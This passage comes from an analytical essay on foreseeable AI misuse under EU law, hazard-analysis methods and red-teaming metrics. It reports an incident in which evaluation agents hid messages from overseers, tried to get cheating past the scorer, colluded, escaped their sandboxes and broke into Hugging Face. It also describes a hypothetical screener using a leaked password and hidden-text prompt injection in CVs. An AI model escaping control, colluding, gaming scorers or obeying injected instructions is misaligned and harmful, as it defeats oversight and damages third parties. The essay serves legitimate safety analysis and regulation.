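Some of the gap may reflect sympathy, since the trial, unlike the hearing, had an injured owner who wanted compensation. The participants were also not professional judges. Still, the gap is large, and the warning's failure suggests that reviewers may not be able to correct for what they know just by being careful.

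Part of the change in people's estimates may be rational. Suppose that an engineer thinks the annual probability of a flood is either 5% or 20%, and considers both equally likely. Her overall estimate is 12.5%. If a flood then occurs, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the 20% figure from one half to four fifths:

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8

Her new estimate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. She is right to use 17% to plan for next year, but she should use 12.5% to judge whether the city acted reasonably last year, because the city did not have the flood as evidence. Hindsight bias in court includes the mistake of judging a past decision by an estimate that was updated after the outcome was known.

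This is a strong reason to record the list of misuses before release. If a reviewer first opens the file after an employee has sued, the dismissals will look obvious and every other entry will look like padding. The reviewer may then judge a provider negligent for a reasonable omission, or accept a careless provider's poor list because it happened to include the misuse that occurred. A dated list, with the provider's estimates and the entries it rejected, lets a reviewer judge the work as it stood at release. The provider can still add to the list later, as the duty to keep the process running requires, if it keeps the earlier versions.

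A regulator could go further and reproduce the conditions of Kamin and Rachlinski's first group. It would remove everything dated after release from the file, give the file to several experts who have not heard about the incident, and ask them which misuses they would expect. If most of them name the dismissals, the provider should have named them too. Such experts would be difficult to find after a famous incident.

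### The attack on Hugging Face

Foreseeability is now the subject of a lawsuit over a well-known AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they used this server to post messages to each other and to reach the internet. They then used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

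Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned communication. Many were trying to get their cheating past the scorer. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, the models "were told to hack", but nobody told them to break into another company's servers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at cyberattacks and could act destructively to complete a task, yet removed safeguards during testing and used an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of agents more than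 80 times during testing. The state relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case does not directly test the AI Act's definition. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state seeks an injunction, repayment of losses and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. In its statement, which Smalley reproduces, the company cited a technical report, an independent investigation and stronger safeguards. It objected that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found, but neither conceded nor denied that the attack was foreseeable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident"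 in July. But an event can be foreseeable even if it has never happened before, as the first flood at a badly designed bridge would be.

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. Few people could have predicted that agents would encode messages in directory names and then chain several unknown flaws to reach Hugging Face's servers. It was much easier to predict that agents with strong hacking skills, few safeguards and a network connection might escape their sandbox. A safety assessment needs the general description, just as the designer of a machine press must anticipate that an operator will bypass the guard without knowing which brand of tape they will use.

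On that description, the answers to the four questions mostly favour California. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent leaving a message for others on 12 May and another gaining unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. The EU's Code of Practice had listed loss of control as a risk a year earlier. The tests were meant to measure hacking ability. As for motive, the agents, like the operator with a jammed press, had tasks they could not finish within the rules. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

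OpenAI can fairly argue that the early signals were harder to recognize at the time. The company writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them should have triggered a response. Anyone who reads the timeline today knows which signals mattered, but in May the same team may have seen hundreds of other oddities that led nowhere. A court would need those records to judge how much the important signals stood out. According to the complaint, OpenAI has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. If so, it is withholding evidence that could help its own case. The figure of 80 losses of control also doesn't show how many happened before July.

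The argument that every major lab has the same problem can help either side, depending on when the other labs found it. OpenAI had more reason to expect such behaviour if they had seen it before July. If they found it only by looking afterwards, their discoveries prove little about what anyone could have foreseen in June. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a separate suit by four non-profits against OpenAI and its main competitors, supports the second sequence. It alleges that reports of investigations into similar events at several companies, eventually numbering in the thousands, followed the July attack. After those reports, no large developer can plausibly leave such an escape off its list.

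The available precautions also matter, because it is less reasonable to ignore a risk that is easy to reduce. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had in early July might not have done as well, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for the investigation.

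### Harm without a human misuser

It is doubtful that an attack like this counts as misuse under EU law. The main model was for internal research only, and the AI Act generally exempts testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. But the same behaviour could occur in a product on sale. Suppose the CV company gives its screener internet access to confirm applicants' previous jobs. A recruiter uses it exactly as the manual instructs, but when the screener fails to confirm one job, it finds a leaked password online and logs in to the former employer's personnel database.

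Whether this is misuse depends on what "use" means in the Act's definition. On a narrow reading, only a person or organisation can use a system. Interaction with other software may lead to misuse, but someone must still be using the product. The recruiter used the screener for its intended purpose, so on this reading the system malfunctioned or showed a dangerous tendency, but was not misused.

On a broader reading, a system is misused if interaction with another system leads it to operate outside its purpose. One exchange in the Hugging Face attack would fit this reading well. According to OpenAI, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Many other actions in the attack fit less well, because they came from the models' own persistence with a task.

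The narrow reading fits the word "use" better, but a provider gains little by relying on it. If the recruiter used the screener as intended, the break-in is a risk of intended use, and Article 9's duties are more explicit for intended use than for misuse. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice covers the same danger under loss of control. A checker should therefore accept the scenario under any of these headings, but should reject a file that omits it because no human misused the system.

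## How does hazard analysis list possible misuses?

The four questions about foreseeability help only with misuses that somebody has already thought of. Hazard analysis is a structured way to think of more. The analyst starts from a description of the system, its users and its setting, derives possible harms, and writes down each step so that others can follow it. *AI Risk Management*, the draft European standard, puts reasonably foreseeable misuse in its own clause under risk identification. A provider that follows the draft would therefore search for misuses, which the wording of Article 9 does not clearly require.

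Some methods start from a taxonomy of harms, and the analyst asks whether the system could cause each one. Others start from the system, and the analyst works out how each part could fail and what people might do with it.

### Checklists of known harms

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a taxonomy of AI risks built from other taxonomies. The team searched the literature, found 17,288 records, and kept 74 documents after screening and suggestions from experts. These documents contained 1,725 risks. The team tried to sort the risks into an existing taxonomy and revised it until it worked. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and 87% of the risks fit into it. A second scheme sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they are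 caused before or after deployment.

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. If the CV company does this, the subdomain on security vulnerabilities readily brings to mind the applicant's hidden text. The recruiter's dismissals could go under unfair discrimination, overreliance and unsafe use, or declining employment quality, but none of those definitions mentions dismissal. An analyst who hasn't already considered that misuse may read all three without thinking of it.

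A hazard analysis could entirely miss the manager who reads a gap as illness. The privacy entry in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* covers systems that leak personal data or infer private information. Here the manager draws the inference, so an analyst could in good faith mark the entry "not applicable".

A provider that uses a single list can miss many risks. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed for the repository covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% covered risks from several AI systems interacting, the category that would include the message board in the Hugging Face attack. Lists also go out of date, so a provider should record which version it used. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), one update added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

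Nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort the same new risk into the same subdomain. This limitation is more awkward for a checker, because two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether an entry applies. The search also left out single-sector taxonomies, and a list made for hiring might have named dismissals.

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, built its hazard taxonomy for testing chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve categories. Five cover violent, nonviolent and sexual crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, and indiscriminate weapons. The other seven are self-harm (including suicide), hate, defamation, sexual content, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. A working group chose the categories by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members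 were researchers and engineers.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) says the group developed an earlier version over ten weeks, refining the definitions by writing and reviewing test prompts and comparing the result with 17 other taxonomies. Writing prompts keeps the categories concrete, since a tester must be able to write a request for each. MLCommons says the current benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private. But version 1.0 covers only what a chatbot writes in reply to a single message, and none of its twelve categories is about decisions on who gets or keeps a job. That is reasonable for a chatbot benchmark, but a hiring company that borrowed the list would miss its most important misuses.

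Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which Nahema Marchal and colleagues published in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), is based on about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It groups them by tactic. Some tactics exploit what a system can do, for instance to impersonate someone or fake evidence, while others attack the system itself, for instance with prompt injection. Most of the incidents needed little technical skill.

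Every entry is therefore strong evidence that a provider of a similar system could have foreseen the same misuse. But the list depends on what journalists notice, so it misses private judgments like the manager's.

### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A small team goes through the drawings of a plant one section at a time. It states what should happen there, for example that a pump moves 200 litres of acid a minute into a tank. It then combines each aspect of that intention, such as flow or temperature, with a short list of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. "Reverse" and "flow" together describe acid running back towards the pump. The team asks what could cause this, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards are enough, records the answer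 and goes on to the next word. The guide words are not specific to chemistry. They are useful because a tired team would otherwise skip the combinations that seem silly.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail. For each failure, she notes the effect, the cause and any control that would detect it. She then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores.

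Suppose the CV company has a filter that removes invisible text. Rismani and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, and the first three are easy to apply here:

- Loss: the filter does not run.
- Partial: it removes white text but leaves text in one-point type.
- Exceeding: it also removes the pale grey headings from an honest applicant's CV, and her score drops.

The fourth type is unintended behaviour, such as a filter that runs two lines together so that two jobs look like one. If the partial failure has a severity of 5, a likelihood of 6 and a detection difficulty of 8, its risk priority number is 5 × 6 × 8 = 240. The company would address the failures with the highest numbers first. A checker should ask for the separate scores, because a severe, rare failure (10 × 2 × 3) and a trivial, common one (2 × 6 × 5) both come to 60.

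In FMEA, the analyst looks for failures, but nothing in the screener fails when the recruiter uses it to score her colleagues. The analyst will find this misuse only if they treat the recruiter's own work as the process, with "choose which CVs to upload" as one of its steps. Rismani and colleagues did something similar for a filmmaker who uses an image generator. They listed as one failure the filmmaker selecting a picture that could harm a particular audience.

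System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, makes this wider view its starting point. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it on the premise that accidents come from inadequate control, including cases in which every component works. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it with FMEA on this point: STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of a risk. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted its four steps to AI systems. For the CV screener, they might go like this:

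1. State the losses and hazards. A loss is something of value that a person could lose, such as a job or privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to one, for instance that the screener scores people who have not applied for anything.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. The head of department instructs the recruiter, who uploads CVs to the screener and receives scores and summaries as feedback. The provider influences the recruiter through the manual and through technical limits.
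3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Somebody may fail to take it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Here, the recruiter uploads CVs when the people are current staff.
4. Work out why that might happen. The recruiter may believe that the score measures somebody's value to the company, or her boss may have given her two days to choose. The diagram may also show no feedback from the recruiter to the provider, in which case the provider would never find out.

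In Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's adaptation, a component's place in the diagram depends on how it is used. In one of their cases, a doctor controls an alarm for sepsis in premature babies if she is free to ignore it, but the alarm effectively controls her if the hospital requires her to follow it. The screener's place changes in the same way when an employer's personnel software rejects everyone who scores below 60. They also add a cause that ordinary STPA seldom considers, where retraining or an update changes what the system can do without a matching change to the safeguards.

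### A grid of 64 cells

The CV company could build a simple grid from HAZOP's guide words. It picks four kinds of user: the recruiter, the manager, the applicant (whose CV goes into the system, even if he never sees the screen) and the administrator who connects the screener to the employer's other software. The four functions are upload, scoring, summary and export. The company keeps four guide words and gives them meanings that suit an office:

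- No: a step that should happen does not.
- More: somebody does something more often, or to more people, than intended.
- As well as: something extra comes along.
- Other than: somebody uses different material or has a different aim.

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. The table fills in eight of them.

| User, function, guide word | Possible misuse | Safeguard, and how to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, upload, other than | Uploads the CVs of current staff to choose whom to dismiss | Accept only CVs from the vacancy's own form; try to upload others |
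| Recruiter, scoring, more | Rewords the advertisement and rescores until a favourite comes top | Show the number of runs to a second person; repeat the trick and see whether it shows |
| Recruiter, summary, no | Never opens the summaries and rejects on the score alone | Hide the score until the summary is open; watch recruiters in a trial |
| Manager, summary, as well as | Concludes from a two-year gap that the applicant has been ill | Leave out dates; ask managers in a trial what they conclude with and without them |
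| Applicant, upload, as well as | Adds an instruction in white text | Strip invisible text; compare scores for CVs with and without instructions |
| Applicant, upload, more | Applies under several names to learn which CV gets an interview | Flag near-identical CVs; submit altered copies |
| Administrator, export, no | Passes scores to software that rejects applicants with no human review | Export only applications that a recruiter has opened; test the connection |
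| Applicant, export, more | None found: applicants have no account, and the export file holds only an application number and a score | Try to export without an account; plant text in a CV and look for it in the file |

The last row shows how to justify an empty cell. It gives two facts about the system, either of which a tester could disprove. "Unlikely" would not be an adequate justification, nor would "not applicable" without a reason.

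The guideline by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, as its running example. In the row for a judge entering data, the cell for doing so too early or too late is marked "not applicable" without a reason. But a judge could decide on a sentence first and then run the program to get a number that supports it. An analyst who had to explain why timing was "not applicable" might have thought of this misuse.

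A fifth function adds 16 cells, and eight functions make 128. At ten minutes a cell, going from four functions to eight increases the work from under 11 hours to a little over 21. The number of cells grows much faster if the analyst also examines pairs of functions. For example, if the screener can also look up former employers online, an applicant's hidden text might send it to a web page that he wrote. An analyst who examined the upload and the online search separately would miss this misuse. Four functions form six pairs. Each function in a pair takes one of four guide words, which gives 16 combinations, so with four users the company would have 6 × 16 × 4 = 384 cells to consider. Eight functions form 28 pairs and give 1,792 cells, or about 300 hours of work. Nobody can count a general chatbot's functions, so the analyst has to choose which part of the grid to examine and justify that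 choice.

### What a checker can do with the grid

A checker can see at once whether every cell has an answer. She can follow any row to the safeguard, then to the test report and its date. She can also work backwards from the product's safeguards. If no row mentions one of them, the company either left a known misuse out of the grid or never updated the file. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon find a similar advantage in STPA, because an analyst can trace a harm to the data, the model or the user, and so to whoever could have prevented it.

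She can also redo some cells herself. If the company filled in 10 of the 64 without thinking and she picks 12 at random, she has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 10. This works only if she recognises a thoughtless answer, so she should write her own answers before she reads the company's.

But even a perfect grid can omit a misuse, because a cell can hold more than one. The recruiter's "upload, other than" cell contains the dismissals. It could also contain CVs she copied from a networking site, belonging to people who never applied and don't know she is scoring them. Once the company has written in the dismissals, the cell looks finished, so all 64 cells may have answers while coverage remains far below 100%.

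Broadly worded hazards make this worse. One hazard in the COMPAS example is that the judge misuses the system. Any misuse by a judge falls under it, so the analyst can link every entry to a hazard without saying what the judge did.

A missing row in a grid is harder to notice than a blank cell. The company's grid has no row for an employee who has a login but no part in hiring, and who looks up her former husband's application, so her 16 cells don't show up as blanks. A taxonomy can help here because its privacy entry might prompt the analyst to ask who else can read the summaries. Checking a finished grid against a taxonomy takes little time and catches some omissions. A taxonomy is weaker as the only method, because an analyst can tick its 24 boxes in a few minutes without thinking about any particular user.

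### Evidence on which method finds more

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA and FMEA with fault trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven, analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. They had two hours of training per method and then two hours for the task. The experiment measured success by the number of safety requirements each group derived.

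| Method | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took the longest. Its share of requirements was 36% higher than FMEA's, and it took 23% more time, so it was no slower per requirement. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

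The figures in the first column add up to exactly 100%, so they probably show how long each list was compared with the others. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner would get that total if they divided the length of each list by the combined length of all three, counting a requirement twice when two groups found it. The only other explanation is that no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door. The second column is better evidence of breadth, and STPA's lead over FMEA there is small.

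The experiment also produced only nine group lists, three per method, and no group worked without a method, so it can't show whether any of the three beats an ordinary discussion. The students were looking for flaws in machine control, where users seldom want to cheat.

In case studies of a text-to-image system, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and use by an artist. They first interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each.

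The lists differed more in content than in length. Using both methods, the analysts found that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. They found only through STPA that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver those requirements too late for the engineers to use, because they had applied FMEA to the filters and not to the people who order them. The analysts used both methods unchanged, though neither was designed for social harms.

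The same lead author ran all six analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced another. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues note that results depend on how the analyst draws the system, and that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate. In the later paper, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. Two independent lists in the file give a checker better evidence of effort than one long list.

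*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most concerned road vehicles, ships and robots, and none concerned hiring. Only two included the development process in their diagrams. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss is very different from emergency braking, and the CV company would be relying on a method that has hardly been tried on products like its own.

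### Lists written by language models

Language models can now do much of the writing. AHA!, a tool that Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, fills in a grid much like the one above. It pairs the people a system affects with common kinds of bad AI behavior, turns each pair into a short unfinished story, and has crowd workers and a language model complete it with a harm. For five systems, it generated 4,113 examples of possible harms. The crowd and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone.

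Nine professionals who work on responsible AI tried the tool and found harms they believed they would have missed. They also saw that it could replace the work of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them. It listed about 823 harms per system on average, which would take almost 14 hours to read at a minute each.

Farsight (Zijie Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that helps developers identify possible harms while they write the instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports of related incidents and lets developers explore and edit a language model's suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. This skill is more useful than a long list of harms, because a developer who has learned to look for misuse can also notice it when the product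 changes.

ExploreGen (2024), by Viviane Herdel and colleagues, generates possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the AI Act. Practitioners who reviewed its output for facial recognition found the uses realistic, though many were new to them. Qi and colleagues date the first use of ChatGPT for STPA to 2023. That study, on emergency braking and electricity demand, found the model too unreliable to work alone, but suggested that it could outperform human experts in a well-designed collaboration.

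All these studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model can draft all 1,792 cells of the larger grid in less time than a team needs to draft a dozen. The time it takes to write the list is therefore no longer a good reason to leave out combinations, although somebody still has to judge the answers.

A long hazard analysis used to be some evidence of effort, but a provider can now generate one in an afternoon without anybody reading it. The checker should look for signs that people worked on it, such as entries they rejected with reasons, or a design that changed because of a particular entry. She can also give a public model the product's description and ask it for misuses herself. If misuses the provider dismissed come up on the first attempt, the provider will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

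## How does red-teaming find possible misuses?

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as hostile or careless users and try to make a system cause harm. It can confirm a misuse that the hazard analysis already lists, and it sometimes finds new ones. For example, a hazard analysis may predict that an applicant will hide an instruction in white text in a CV, but the company doesn't know whether the trick works until somebody uploads such a CV.

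In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had crowdworkers chat with language models and try to draw out harmful answers. They released a dataset of 38,961 attempts. Those models are long obsolete, but some later studies took their categories of harm from the dataset, as Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as Attack Success?*

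The term has since come to cover many different activities. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined industry exercises and the research literature, and concluded that it was still unclear what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They accept red-teaming as a "big-tent idea" but warn that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The CV company could truthfully write "we red-teamed the screener" after one afternoon with two engineers or after three months with forty testers, so a checker has to find out what the testers did.

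### From scope to retest

Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that the team starts with possible real-world harms and works backwards to the ways someone might cause them. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. Its testers play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to trigger harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content.

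The scope of a red-teaming exercise largely determines what the testers can find. If the CV company tells its team to "attack the model", they will soon try hidden text but will have no reason to upload the CVs of current staff. If it tells them to look for ways someone could unfairly lose a job, they may try both.

Next, the company recruits testers. A programmer can test tricks such as hiding text in a file, but a recruiter who has had to cut a department will think of uses that the programmer would not. To find out whether managers would take an employment gap as a sign of illness, the company needs testers who have managed staff. These testers should read the summaries and write down what they think of each applicant, without knowing that the company is interested in gaps.

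The company also has to decide what the testers may use and for how long. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it would do if they failed, while testing the finished product shows what customers face. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic gives results with and without safeguards for an agent that works in a web browser. Professional testers prepared web pages with hidden instructions. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, these attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards. The product always runs with some safeguards, but customers don't have to use the strongest set, so a checker would also need the success rate with only the basic protection.

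Testers repeat their attempts because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender stereotypes with prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss". They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Testers must then decide which results count as harmful. A program can compare a CV's score with and without the hidden text, but judging whether an answer would help a criminal usually takes a person or another model. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful aims. A panel of five models re-examined each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed that it was real. That rule reduces false alarms, but it may discard a real success that only three judges recognise.

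The testers record what they tried, and the developer fixes what it can and tests again. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's refusals), adds a countermeasure and retests. But repeating the original attack may show only that the developer has blocked that wording. To guard against this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

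Retesting also matters when a supplier updates its model, even if nobody has fixed anything. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's code. The CV company should therefore rerun every attack that has ever worked whenever the model inside its screener changes.

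### Explorers, experts and automated attackers

In open-ended exploration, testers have a product and a general idea of the harm but no script. Microsoft's team wondered how criminals might use a persuasive language model, so they connected one to speech software and built a demonstration of an automated scam caller. This gave Microsoft a new entry for its list of misuses and evidence that the misuse was feasible. It didn't show how often the misuse would occur, but one example is enough to show that a misuse belongs on the list. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes such exercises as a type of "existence proof".

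Expert testers know one field well, so they can judge how serious a result is. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on specialists where neither they nor a language model could assess the output, for instance in medicine and cybersecurity. Current models have far more knowledge, so a provider may now be right to use one as a judge, but the provider should still show that the model's judgments match those of specialists on a sample of outputs.

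Experts also notice problems outside the model. In one operation, Microsoft's team found that a video-processing product contained an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal systems. Chatting with the model would not have revealed this. For the CV screener, an employment lawyer would probably miss a weak password page, but might see that an employment gap in a summary is parental leave and that rejecting the applicant because of it may be illegal.

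Automated testing uses another model to write attacks, read the responses and try again. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. By comparison, the original GPT-5 system card reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or roughly 12 hours each, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

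Automation also makes it practical to repeat the same tests on each new version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent on 61 requests that break its rules and 61 that it should help with, running each ten times. The model refused 89.00% of the forbidden requests and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. The second figure is needed because a model that refused every request would score 100% on the first.

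Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from fixed tests, which measure harms that somebody has already defined. An automated attacker has a similar limitation if its designers choose the goal. A program rewarded for raising a CV's score will try thousands of hidden instructions but never discover that a recruiter could use the system to choose whom to dismiss. The company could have a model play a recruiter who has to cut a department, but a person or another model would first have to suggest that role.

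### One system, two success rates

The attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that a scorer counts as producing a harmful result. A provider may cite it to show that a new version is safer than the last, or that its product is safer than a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often doesn't support such conclusions, because the two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity and each must measure it accurately. They liken the usual mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

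The table shows how far a rate can move while the system stays the same.

| System | What stayed the same | What changed | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks (Anthropic) | 8,000 attempts in 40 scenarios | Share of attempts, or share of scenarios with at least one success | 0.56% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, hidden instructions (Anthropic) | 1,130 attacks | 1 attempt or 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
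| GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions (Anthropic; OpenAI) | 15 attempts | 1,130 attacks or 1,810 | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 2 7B (Chouldechova and colleagues) | 160 requests | 1 try or 50, with a different judge and setting | 31% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B (Wan and colleagues) | 520 responses | Which program scored them | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (Wan and colleagues) | 1,040 responses, marked from 1 to 5 | Count only a 5, or anything from 3 up | 1.3% | 4.6% |

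An attack is much more likely to succeed at least once if it is tried many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, this is 14% after 15 attempts, 39% after 50 and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, because its own method got 392 responses per request and the rival got only one.

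The right number of tries depends on the misuse. An applicant who sends one CV gets one try, while somebody who applies under twenty names gets twenty. A criminal who automates the attempts may get thousands unless the provider notices. A provider should explain why the number it chose fits the people it is worried about.

The average success rate also doesn't show which scenarios the successes came from. In the coding tests on Claude Opus 5, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If these had been spread at random across the 40 scenarios, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did, so some scenarios must have been much easier to break than others. In a second set of tests, where the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate per attempt was almost the same (0.54%), but every success came from a single scenario out of 14. The developer might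 fix that weakness with a single change, but needs to search more widely to address the coding result.

The choice of scoring method can affect a red-teaming result as much as the choice of attack. Wan and colleagues applied eight published scoring methods to the same responses. Of the 520 responses from Llama 3, a human annotator counted 26 (5%) as successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used program, counted 10 (1.9%) and missed the annotator's other 16, which were mostly fake news, fake reviews and other misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 40 (7.7%), but 32 of these were apparently refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. On the older Llama 2, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 4.4% and the moderation tool gave 3.5%. A provider could therefore present either model as the safer one by choosing its scorer, although the human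 labels show little difference between them.

One person assigned the labels, and another might disagree about what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. Of the 76 papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

The CV company also has to choose what counts as a success, even though its results are numbers. Suppose it adds a hidden instruction to 500 CVs. The score rises by at least one point in 200 of them, by at least ten points in 45, and by enough to reach the interview shortlist in 10. The company can truthfully report a success rate of 40%, 9% or 2%. It also has to score the same CVs twice without the instruction, because a language model's score may change by a point even when the CV doesn't. As with the test thresholds under Article 9, the company should define success before testing,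 and it should keep all the scores.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of harmless results wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless results, a true success rate of 1% gives an expected reported rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%. If the company then fixes the problem completely, the reported rate falls only to 2%, so the fix looks like a modest improvement. The judge's error rate can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

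Finally, the requests themselves may be harmless. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They found that only one of the study's ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. Answering the other nine raises a model's attack success rate without harming anyone.

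### Rewarding variety

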